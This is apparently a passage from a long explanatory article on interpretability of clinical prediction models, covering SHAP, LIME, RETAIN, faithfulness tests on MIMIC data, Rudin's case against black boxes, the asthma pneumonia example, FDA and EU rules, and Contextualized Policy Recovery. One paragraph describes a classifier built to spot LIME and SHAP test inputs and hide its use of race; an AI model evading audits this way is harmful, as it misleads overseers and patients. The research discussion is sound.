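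The methods can also agree. On images, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.90 between SHAP and LIME. Agreement would not prove that either is right, because both depend on altered inputs and can share the same error. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that no single attribution method can approximate every model faithfully. In Krishna and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 86% of responses described either settling disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or not knowing how to settle them.

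### Attention weights and RETAIN

Attention offers an explanation from inside the model. An attention layer gives each earlier visit a weight, usually with all the weights adding up to 1, and uses these weights to combine the visits. In an ordinary recurrent network with attention, though, each weight applies to an internal state that already mixes several visits, so a large weight doesn't necessarily mean that the corresponding visit mattered.

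Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed a network to avoid that mixing. They trained it to predict heart failure on data from a health system with 263,683 patients, and reported accuracy comparable to a recurrent network's. It works as follows:

1. A fixed table of weights, E, turns each visit's record xⱼ into a list of numbers vⱼ. This step is linear and uses that visit alone.
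2. One recurrent network reads the visits from latest to earliest and gives each visit a single weight αⱼ. These weights add up to 1.
3. A second recurrent network gives each visit a list of weights βⱼ, one for each number in vⱼ, all between −1 and 1.
4. The model multiplies each vⱼ by its two sets of weights and adds up the results over all visits.
5. A last table of weights, W, turns that sum into a score, and a standard function turns the score into a probability.

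Because steps 1, 4 and 5 only multiply and add before the final conversion, Choi and colleagues can split the score into one contribution for each variable k at each visit j:

contribution of xⱼₖ = αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ) × xⱼₖ

Eₖ is the column of E for variable k, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The contributions plus a constant equal the score exactly.

The output is not linear in the measurements, although the formula looks like a coefficient times a measurement. The two recurrent networks compute the weights, α and β, from the same visits that the weights then multiply. Choi and colleagues hold the weights fixed when they calculate contributions, but in a real patient, a different measurement would also change the weights.

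A one-variable example shows how a weight that depends on the input can mislead. Let the score be w × x, where x is creatinine and the network sets w = 2 − x. At x = 1, the weight is 1 and the contribution is 1. Someone who took the weight for a fixed coefficient would expect a creatinine of 1.5 to raise the score to 1.5. But the weight falls to 0.5, and the score drops to 0.75. The slope of w(x) × x is w(x) + x × w′(x), where w′(x) is the rate at which the weight changes with x. RETAIN's formula includes only the first term. At x = 1 the two terms cancel, so the true slope is zero. Changing one measurement can also alter the weights on all the other visits, because the α weights must add up to 1.

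RETAIN's contributions therefore show exactly how one score was calculated, but they are a poor guide to how the score would change if a measurement did. If the weights came only from earlier days, today's measurements could not alter their own weights.

Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights in language models often correlated poorly with gradient measures of importance, and that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a prediction may have more than one valid explanation, so a second set of weights doesn't refute the first. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately from the rest of the trained model. The reply weakens the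 claim that attention can never explain a prediction, but researchers still have to test whether the weights in a particular clinical model are informative.

### A believable explanation can be false

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it matches what an informed reader expects. A doctor at the bedside can judge plausibility but usually cannot check faithfulness.

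An antibiotic model that had mostly learned to repeat the previous day's decision would score well on the MIMIC-III data. An explanation that attributed its recommendation to fever and a high white cell count would satisfy most doctors, even though it would be false. A doctor might then expect the model to stop recommending the drug once the infection cleared, when it would keep recommending it because the patient had received it the day before.

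Slack and colleagues, cited by Krishna and colleagues, deliberately built a classifier that would lead to false explanations of this kind. It used race to judge real people but switched to a harmless input when it detected the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate. Both methods learn about a model from its behaviour on these records, so their explanations could point to the harmless input and hide the use of race.

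Plausible explanations can also make people think better of a tool without helping them use it. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies and found that attributions were more often linked to better perceptions among clinicians than to a clear effect on their decisions.

### Tests on clinical records

Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing inputs. If an explanation has identified the inputs the model relies on, removing the top-ranked ones should change the prediction a lot (comprehensiveness), and removing the low-ranked ones should change it little (sufficiency). These tests have the same weakness as the methods they assess, because each removal creates an artificial patient. An explanation should at least score better than a random ranking of the inputs.

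*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests six explanation methods on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive-care database. The researchers trained three networks on each of three tasks and explained about 1,000 samples. LIME did worse than random ranking in three of the nine combinations of network and task, as did DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference patient back through the network's layers. SHAP did better than random ranking in all nine, but explaining the 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take an estimated 300 hours.

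Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope of the output along a straight line from a baseline to the patient, also beat random ranking every time and beat SHAP in seven of nine. The most faithful method overall combined attention weights with gradients. It applied only to the six combinations with attention layers, where it beat Integrated Gradients in four and ran about 15 times faster. LIME used only 200 altered copies per patient, so more copies might improve its result but would take longer.

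This only partly supports attention's defenders, because the successful method doesn't use the raw weights alone. Yeo and colleagues tested raw weights on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, using the four networks for which they had attention scores. The weights were less faithful than Integrated Gradients on three networks and slightly more faithful on the fourth.

The same study measured plausibility separately, by checking whether the highest-scoring measurements were ones that a standard scale of organ failure counts as severe. For a transformer called STraTS, the two measures ranked the methods differently:

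| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Plausibility (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| TSR, a gradient method adapted to time series | 0.071 | 0.595 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.067 | 0.577 |
| WinIT, which removes inputs over a window of time | 0.032 | 0.621 |
| Raw attention | 0.016 | 0.551 |
| Random | 0.007 | 0.502 |

A hospital that chose the method with the most medically plausible explanations would pick WinIT, which is less than half as faithful as TSR on this network.

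Smoothness over time is appealing but can also mislead. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, applied 14 methods to a network that predicts circulatory failure every five minutes from 231 variables. For many of the methods, the explanation changed sharply from one step to the next, although the patient was already in failure and could hardly have changed much in five minutes. Some methods used measurements taken after the moment they were explaining. RETAIN gave nearly every variable high importance, but only once the failure had begun.

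Yadav and Subbian favoured methods, such as DynaMask, that learn which inputs to mask and reward explanations that change gradually. They judged the results by eye, on two patients. Yeo and colleagues tested DynaMask on other records and found it less faithful than Integrated Gradients on all five of their networks, with plausibility close to chance. The inputs a network relies on may change abruptly even when a patient's condition changes slowly, and an explanation that smooths over those jumps would hide a fault that developers need to see.

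Yeo and colleagues also tried to give the network's internal quantities clinical names. Their method learns a dictionary of recurring patterns in the internal state, each tied to a few variables and particular stretches of time, and a language model then labels the patterns. One group of patterns corresponded to shock that required drugs to maintain blood pressure. Four clinicians rated a sample of 30 labels, with averages between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. The method was the most faithful on four of the five networks, but its faithfulness score on STraTS was only 0.016, which the researchers attribute to how that network mixes variables. When they retrained the whole system, the variables in matching patterns overlapped by 77%, so the patterns depend partly on the training run.

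The researchers had a language model turn the patterns into written explanations. Clinicians preferred these to explanations based on Integrated Gradients for their reasoning and usefulness, but the two were nearly tied on faithfulness. Without the labels, the patterns were no longer clearly better than ordinary attributions. The researchers warn that a language model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from almost any input, regardless of what the network computed.

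## The argument that medicine should avoid black boxes

If an added explanation can be false without the doctor being able to tell, hospitals could refuse to use models that need one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for doing so. Applied to medicine, the argument runs:

1. Clinicians must be able to detect a model's errors.
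2. To detect them, clinicians have to see the model's reasoning.
3. Post hoc explanations do not reliably show that reasoning.
4. Interpretable models perform about as well as black boxes.
5. High-stakes care should therefore use interpretable models.

Rudin's policy proposal is narrower than this conclusion. For certain high-stakes decisions, she would forbid a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. She had not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but accepted that one might exist.

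Ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists remain divided over whether clinical AI must be explainable. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications from a six-year period and found neither a consensus nor a trend. They conclude that the arguments count against black boxes that act on their own, but do not make explainability necessary when a clinician still makes the decision.

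### The model that learned asthma was protective

The most famous evidence for the second premise comes from a US project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate method produced readable if-then rules, and one of them was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

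The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) gives another likely reason, suggested by the project's doctors, which is that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek care sooner.

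Some invented numbers show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose that under usual care 8% of asthma patients die, against 11% of other patients. If hospitals sent everyone home, the figures would be 25% and 15%. Then

P(death | asthma, usual care) = 0.08, less than P(death | no asthma, usual care) = 0.11

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 0.25, more than P(death | no asthma, sent home) = 0.15

A model trained on hospital records estimates the risks under usual care, but the decision to send someone home depends on the risks at home. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the mistake. Those patients also received usual care, so the asthma rule would improve the model's score.

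### What exposed the asthma rule

The researchers could see the rule because the model was readable, but they also needed common sense to notice that it was odd. Caruana writes that "you don't need a background in medicine to question this rule". The researchers took it to the doctors at the next project meeting, and the doctors used their clinical knowledge to work out the cause.

They also had to know what the model was for. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under usual care would be right to keep the asthma rule. The rule becomes an error only when a hospital uses the prediction to decide whom to admit.

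The case doesn't quite support the second premise as stated, because the researchers never saw how the neural network reached its predictions. They read a different model trained on the same data and inferred that the network had probably learned the same thing. They could also have tested the network directly by entering the same patient's data with and without asthma and comparing the two predictions.

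Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that the team could have repaired the network, for instance by retraining it without asthma patients. The team rejected the network because they didn't know what else in it needed repair. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have thought to check for that error.

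Later work gave some support to this worry. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a generalized additive model with pairwise terms. This resembles logistic regression, except that a curve replaces each coefficient:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + … + terms for a few pairs of variables

A reader can look at every curve in the model, and its accuracy was close to that of the other methods Caruana and colleagues tried. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that the earlier rules had not shown. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive care explains these patterns too, but they did not establish this.

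So the case supports a weaker premise, that someone has to think of the right question to test a black box, while a readable model can show patterns nobody thought to ask about. A reader will still miss an error that looks normal. If intensive care had been slightly less effective, asthma patients might have died at the same rate as everyone else. The asthma term would then have been close to zero and probably surprised nobody, though sending those patients home would have been just as dangerous.

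### Repairing the error

With a readable model, the team could correct the asthma term by hand, setting it to zero or making it positive. Deleting asthma from the data before training is worse, and Caruana advises against it. Other inputs that tend to accompany asthma, such as wheezing, could carry part of the same pattern, where it would be harder for a reader to recognise.

Editing the asthma term makes the model safer, but the term's value then no longer comes from the data. Setting it to zero would mean that asthma makes no difference, which the doctors did not believe. A positive value has to come from medical knowledge or other studies, because the records contain few asthma patients whom doctors sent home.

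The philosopher Alex John London draws a different lesson from the case in a 2019 essay that Blackman and Veerapen quote. He argues that the records could not show what risk any patient, asthmatic or not, would face without treatment. If the data included the treatments, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. On this view, the researchers needed data that suited their question more than they needed a readable model.

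London is right about where the error came from, but someone still has to notice that the data don't suit the question. In this case, the researchers noticed because they could read the rule. More detailed treatment records would help only if they included enough asthma patients who had gone without intensive care.

### Who has to catch the errors

The first premise makes clinicians responsible for catching errors, but hospitals and regulators can do some of this work by measuring performance. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough validation instead, on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by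 Ghassemi, describes how explanations can still be used to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. A hospital's technical staff could do this, so doctors would not have to interpret explanatory charts during ward rounds.

One objection to black boxes is that a model can pass its tests and then fail in a new setting. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists in development but could not grade many images from a Thai hospital with poor lighting. Explanations would have helped little there, since staff could find the problem by counting the rejected images. The example supports local monitoring more strongly than it supports readable models.

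Monitoring works less well for a single patient. A doctor who knows that a model is right 95 times out of 100 still doesn't know whether its prediction for this patient is wrong. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations protect against loss of control, which they think clinical validation alone cannot prevent. Whether explanations help doctors identify wrong predictions is an empirical question, and Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that clinicians often cannot distinguish them from correct ones.

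Another argument concerns responsibility. One author in the review argues that a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with a black box has no rational way to settle the disagreement. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors already handle a similar problem with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors weigh them against everything else they know about the patient.

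The comparison with guidelines is only partly convincing. A guideline normally states which patients it covers and what the recommendation is based on, so a doctor can explain why it doesn't suit a particular patient. A doctor given only a probability of 0.57 has no similar information with which to challenge it.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

London also argues against the second premise by pointing out that much of medicine works without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. McCoy, Brenna and colleagues make the same argument in *Believing in black boxes* (2022), which Blackman and Veerapen quote at length. Their examples include paracetamol, metformin and gastric bypass surgery. They argue that if trials can justify these treatments, testing can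 justify a black-box model.

Both also warn that a convincing mechanism can mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths, but the drugs increased mortality. The clinicians described earlier, who trusted a model because its reasons matched their own, could be misled in the same way.

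But the lithium comparison confuses not knowing how a treatment works with not knowing why it was recommended. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium acts on the brain, but does know that this patient should receive it because the patient has bipolar disorder and trials in such patients showed a benefit. As one of the replies in the review points out, doctors know which factors they weighed when they prescribed lithium. A doctor given a black-box recommendation may not know which facts about the patient led to it.

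Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare the patient with the people in the training data without any explanation of the output. This comparison would show, for example, that the data included few patients over 80. But even if the data included many similar patients, the model could recommend antibiotics mainly because the patient received them yesterday, and the comparison would not show this.

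The doctor also needs to combine the model's output with information the model wasn't given. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not realise this. A list of the score's inputs would be enough to correct that misunderstanding.

In other cases, a list of inputs is not enough, and the doctor also needs to know how much weight the model gave each one. Suppose a doctor sees that a patient is flushed and shivering. If the antibiotic model has already given a lot of weight to the patient's high temperature, the doctor should adjust the model's probability only slightly, because the flushing is largely a sign of the same fever. If the model gave temperature almost no weight, a larger adjustment may be right.

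### Trusting a model because it is reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more general defence of black boxes, which they call computational reliabilism. It holds that a person can have good grounds to believe a model's output if the process that produced it is reliable, even when nobody can follow that process. Evidence of reliability includes validation, tests of whether small changes disrupt the results, and a record of past successes and failures.

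People often justify beliefs this way. They trust a thermometer because it has proved accurate, though few could explain how it works. Some clinicians in the Dutch interviews described their trust in approved laboratory equipment the same way.

In their *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma discuss reliability as necessary but not sufficient for trust, and they don't claim that it settles what a doctor should do. Their critics Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the arguments compelling but distinguish between being justified in believing something and being justified in acting on it. For example, a doctor may have good reason to believe that a patient has a 70% chance of surviving an operation, but whether to operate also depends on what the patient wants.

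Anyone who calls a learned clinical policy reliable also has to specify what it is reliable at. A model trained to imitate doctors may be extremely reliable at predicting what they will prescribe, but that doesn't show that the patient needs it. A policy meant to improve on doctors needs evidence that it leads to better patient outcomes, which researchers rarely have before a trial.

### Whether an approximate explanation is still an explanation

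Rudin supports the third premise with a logical argument as well as examples. If an explanation matched a black box completely, the hospital could use the explanation on its own. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are.

One objection in the review is that simplified models explain things throughout science. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, but it still helps people understand why a heated gas expands. Blackman and Veerapen accept this objection and add that all medical science simplifies.

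It answers the claim that no approximation can explain, but doesn't remove Rudin's practical worry. Chemists know that the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures. Doctors have no comparable guide to when a SHAP chart or a LIME fit will be wrong. In the tests described earlier, faithfulness varied with the method and the network.

Several opponents of mandatory explanations accept the third premise. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) cautions against requiring explanations of black boxes, because at present that would mean requiring post hoc methods. Ghassemi and colleagues also distrust those methods for individual patients. They conclude that hospitals should validate black boxes more carefully, whereas Rudin concludes that hospitals should replace them where they can. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the second premise, which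 is about whether performance tests can find the errors that matter.

### Whether readable models give something up

To support the fourth premise, Rudin says that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the inputs are structured and meaningful, such as ages and laboratory values. She also argues that readability can improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can find and fix faults in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reworking the data led to significant improvements.

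Blackman and Veerapen object on mathematical grounds. Let F be all the models that could perform a task, let I be the interpretable ones among them, and let A(f) be the accuracy of model f. Since I is part of F,

highest A(f) in I ≤ highest A(f) in F

Requiring a hospital to choose a model from I can therefore never raise the best possible accuracy, and may lower it. This is correct, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is, or whether there is one. It also applies to the best model that could exist, while a hospital has to choose among models trained on limited data. Restricting a model's form can help by preventing it from fitting chance patterns in those data.

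The antibiotic task is a difficult case for Rudin's argument. Its inputs are ordinary clinical measurements, yet logistic regression on the current observation did far worse than an LSTM. If plain logistic regression were the only interpretable option, the fourth premise would be false for this task. Models that are linear at each step are an attempt to match the LSTM's performance while remaining interpretable.

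Even if readable models are less accurate, medicine might still have reason to prefer them. London argues that preferring less accurate models exposes patients to avoidable harm. But another author in the review points out that accuracy improves health only through what people do with the output. If doctors ignore or misuse a more accurate model, a slightly less accurate one might do more good. That could justify giving up some accuracy, but only with evidence that doctors make better decisions with the readable model.

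### Consent and fairness

Some writers think that even accurate black boxes are unacceptable because of what doctors owe patients. They argue that a patient who agrees to a treatment should understand the decision, and that doctors cannot explain recommendations they don't understand themselves. Blackman and Veerapen reply that consent has never required knowledge of mechanisms. By one estimate they cite, up to two in three patients have some symptom that doctors never explain in biomedical terms, and these patients can still consent to treatment.

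Most doctors know something about a case but not enough to decide it alone, and they may still be able to judge a model's reasons. For example, a doctor may recognise that a high creatinine is a poor reason to stop a particular drug, even if they could not have decided on the drug alone. Another objection to requiring explanations overlooks these doctors. It holds that a doctor either has other information about the case, and can explain the decision without the model's reasons, or has none, and cannot judge those reasons.

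The fairness argument is that patients should be able to challenge a decision, particularly when hospitals ration scarce treatment. Blackman and Veerapen agree that this rules out a black box that allocates treatment by itself. They think a patient can still challenge a human decision-maker who used one. That is true if the human had reasons independent of the output. If the output determined the decision and the human only approved it, the patient has little more to challenge than if the black box had decided alone.

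### The US test of independent review

The law may require transparency even if the philosophical argument fails, and it may permit a black box even if the argument succeeds. In the US, the main issue is whether decision-support software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
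- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result or a guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, rather than replacing the professional's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on the software.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives its current interpretation of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance dated January 29 that replaced a version issued on January 6. For independent review, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and describe the training data and validation results. It also recommends that the output include relevant information about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

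These recommendations do not exclude neural networks. The FDA asks for an adequate description of the basis for a recommendation "regardless of the complexity of the software", and lists machine learning among the approaches a developer might summarise. But it also says that clearly understanding how the logic applied to the patient will help a professional review a recommendation.

One of its examples comes close to requiring an explanation of individual outputs. In it, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The program fails the independent-review test because the developer has not adequately disclosed the inputs, given enough detail about the datasets, or provided information about the key variables that influenced the recommendations. The example doesn't show whether the program would fail for the last reason alone, or whether a post hoc list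 of variables would fix that problem.

The FDA counts software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, which is stronger under time pressure. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device, even if its model is easy to understand.

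According to the National Law Review, the FDA's January 6 version in at least one place still treated urgency as a reason for software to fail the condition about supporting professional judgement, possibly by oversight. The FDA deleted that reference on January 29, but several of its examples of urgent software still fail both conditions.

For the antibiotic model, a daily decision about stopping treatment may leave enough time for review, but a decision to start antibiotics in septic shock would not. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the new guidance more explicitly permits software to give a single recommendation. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is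 clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The model's use of past measurements could be a greater obstacle. The FDA treats repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern, and software that analyses patterns is a device. It does not class software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood panel and suggests fluids as a device, but it does class software that analyses a series of troponin readings over 24 hours to estimate the damage from a heart attack as one. A model that reads several days of creatinine, heart rate and blood pressure falls between these examples. It might be a device even if a doctor could follow every step of its calculation.

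Classifying software as a medical device brings it under FDA oversight but doesn't ban it, and *Beware explanations from AI in health care* notes that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA has cleared or approved are black boxes. US law thus lets some transparent software avoid device regulation, but doesn't reserve high-stakes care for interpretable models.

### European requirements

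The EU's AI Act places duties on high-risk systems. Medical software is generally high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, which is the case for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A separate list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage. Three provisions of the Act bear on explanation:

- **Article 13** requires developers to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, limitations and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output.
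- **Article 14** requires a design that allows human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limitations, guard against automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it.
- **Article 86** gives a person the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. It covers only systems on the separate list of high-risk uses.

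An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27, 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Hospitals and developers therefore have until August 2028 to prepare most clinical decision support for Articles 13 and 14.

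Oddly, Article 86 may entitle a patient to an explanation if emergency triage software ranked them low, but usually does not if their doctor stopped an antibiotic on the advice of a medical device, because the device is classed as high-risk by a different route.

European data protection law, the GDPR, also gives people rights over automated decisions. Critics in the review by Blackman and Veerapen object that the explicit right to an explanation appears only in a non-binding recital. That objection weakened in February 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice held in a credit-scoring case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The ruling concerns automated decisions, so it has less force where a doctor genuinely weighs the output against other evidence.

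None of these provisions requires an interpretable model, and Article 13 doesn't define how much transparency is enough. A developer could try to comply by pairing a black box with good documentation and a post hoc explanation. But it would be hard to argue that an unfaithful explanation helped the user interpret the output correctly.

### What a model that is linear at each step would satisfy

A linear-at-each-step model gives the doctor an equation for the current output. The equation can show, for example, that temperature added 1.2 to the log-odds and creatinine subtracted 0.5. This would supply some of the information about key variables that was missing from the FDA's mammogram example, and would help users interpret the output as Articles 13 and 14 require. It also avoids the problem described in the third premise for this part of the calculation, because the equation is what the model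 computed.

The equation doesn't describe the training data, the validation results or the patients for whom the model is unsuitable. Developers have to document these separately, as they would for a black box. A readable equation also doesn't give a doctor more time in an emergency.

The influence of the patient's history is harder to explain, because the context encoder, the neural network that sets each day's coefficients, remains a black box. Yesterday's antibiotics may be the main reason for today's recommendation without appearing in the list of today's contributions. A developer who showed only that list could still leave out a key variable.

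The asthma error could also go unnoticed in the encoder. If a patient's history included asthma, the encoder might give less weight to a high breathing rate. The doctor would see a small coefficient for breathing rate, but no term labelled asthma and no single number to correct. To find the error, someone would again have to think of asthma first, then run the encoder with and without it in the history and compare the coefficients.

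## How a model can be linear at each step

Contextualized Policy Recovery, which Deuschel and colleagues released in 2023 and published in 2024, uses two models. A neural network, the context encoder, takes the patient's record up to yesterday and produces a list of weights. Logistic regression then applies those weights to today's measurements. Tomorrow the encoder will produce new weights from a record that is one day longer.

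In symbols:

θₜ = g(x₁, a₁, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

P(aₜ = 1 | history, xₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₜ · xₜ))

Here g is the context encoder and θₜ is the list of weights for day t. The dot means multiplying each measurement by its weight and adding the results. One of the weights is an intercept, a constant that is added to the sum whatever that day's measurements are.

Today's observation, xₜ, is not an input to g, so a different creatinine reading today cannot change any of today's weights. The log-odds are therefore exactly linear in today's measurements, and one more unit of creatinine today always adds creatinine's current weight to them. RETAIN lacks this property because its weights depend on the same measurements that they multiply.

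Because the model is linear at each step, today's temperature cannot change how much today's white cell count matters. The model will therefore miss a rule such as "worry about a fever only if the white cells are also high" unless someone adds that combination as an extra input. It also cannot treat both very low and very high potassium as reasons for the same action, because with a single weight, rising potassium either always counts for the action or always counts against it. Deuschel and colleagues accept these limits because they assume that doctors decide mainly on the patient's current state, and that the history changes how they interpret that state.

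### A worked example

In this invented example, two patients have the same readings today, in standard deviations from the average: temperature +1, white cell count +1 and creatinine +2. Only one received antibiotics yesterday, so the encoder gives their readings different weights.

| | Reading | Weight if untreated yesterday | Contribution | Weight if treated yesterday | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
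| Intercept | | −1.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Temperature | +1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| White cells | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Creatinine | +2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| **Log-odds** | | | **0.0** | | **0.6** |
| **Probability of antibiotics** | | | **50%** | | **65%** |

If both patients had an average creatinine, 0 instead of +2, the weights would stay the same and creatinine would add nothing to either sum. The untreated patient's log-odds would be −0.2, a probability of 45%, and the treated patient's would be 2.4, a probability of 92%.

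High creatinine thus raises the probability from 45% to 50% for one patient and lowers it from 92% to 65% for the other. There is a clinical reason to expect such a difference. Before treatment, failing kidneys may be one more sign of a serious infection, but during treatment they may be a sign that the drug is doing harm.

Ordinary logistic regression could reproduce this table only if a designer added yesterday's treatment, and its product with each measurement, as extra inputs.

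This gets harder as the history grows. Three earlier days with seven measurements and one action each make 24 numbers, and any of them might change any of today's eight weights. That makes 192 possible products, not counting combinations of past events, and the encoder is meant to find the ones that matter.

### How the encoder learns the weights

The data record the doctor's decision, one yes or no for each patient and day, but not how much weight the doctor gave to creatinine. Infinitely many sets of weights could produce the same yes. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review by a group that includes three of the method's developers, calls estimating separate parameters from one observation ill-posed unless the model has further structure. Here the structure comes from using one encoder for all patients. Patients with similar histories tend to get similar weights,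 so each decision also helps to set the weights for other patients.

Training looks for the encoder that makes the following average as small as possible:

(1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ [ −a log p − (1 − a) log(1 − p) ]

N is the number of patients, Tᵢ is the number of days for patient i, a is what the doctor did that day (1 or 0), and p is the model's probability of antibiotics. The formula averages over each patient's days and then over patients, so a long stay doesn't count for more than a short one.

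The expression in brackets is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model is confident and wrong. When the model gives a 92% probability that the doctor will continue antibiotics for the treated patient with average creatinine, the cross-entropy is 0.09 if the doctor continues them and 2.49 if the doctor stops them.

During training, a mistake changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss, which for the weight on measurement j is (p − a) × xⱼ, the error times the reading. Suppose the model gives a 65% probability that the doctor will continue the drug in the treated patient with high creatinine, and the doctor stops it. The error is 0.65, so training lowers the temperature weight in proportion to 0.65 × 1 and the creatinine weight in proportion to 0.65 × 2. The software passes these changes back into the encoder and slightly adjusts its internal tables. If doctors often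 stop antibiotics in treated patients with high creatinine, the encoder gradually learns to produce a negative creatinine weight after treatment.

Deuschel and colleagues add a lasso penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It pulls every weight towards zero, so a measurement keeps a large weight only if that reduces the prediction error by more than it increases the penalty. In ordinary regression, setting a weight to zero removes that measurement for all patients. In this model, the penalty applies to the weights that the encoder produces, so potassium could have a weight of zero for one patient but not for another.

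The researchers tried four values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1. On the antibiotic task, the smallest value performed best on validation patients, so the penalty was light. The encoder was a plain recurrent network or an LSTM with 32 numbers in its internal state, followed by a small network that turned the state into weights.

The black-box models used for comparison had much the same parts. The main difference is that the linear-at-each-step model uses today's measurements only in the final sum.

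### Age and other fixed facts

On the first day there is no history. The encoder starts from a state of all zeros, so every patient gets the same weights. The model is then a logistic regression for the whole population.

Facts that don't change during treatment, such as age, can make the first day's weights specific to the patient. Deuschel and colleagues call these facts static context and use them to set the encoder's starting state. They tested this on the MRI task with age and gender, and the predictions improved. At the first visit, age made the largest difference to the intercept and the weights on the dementia rating, while gender made the largest difference to the weights on the volume of the hippocampus.

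For two example histories, the researchers followed the weights over later visits. The difference in intercept between patients over and under 70 grew with time, and older patients were less likely to get a scan.

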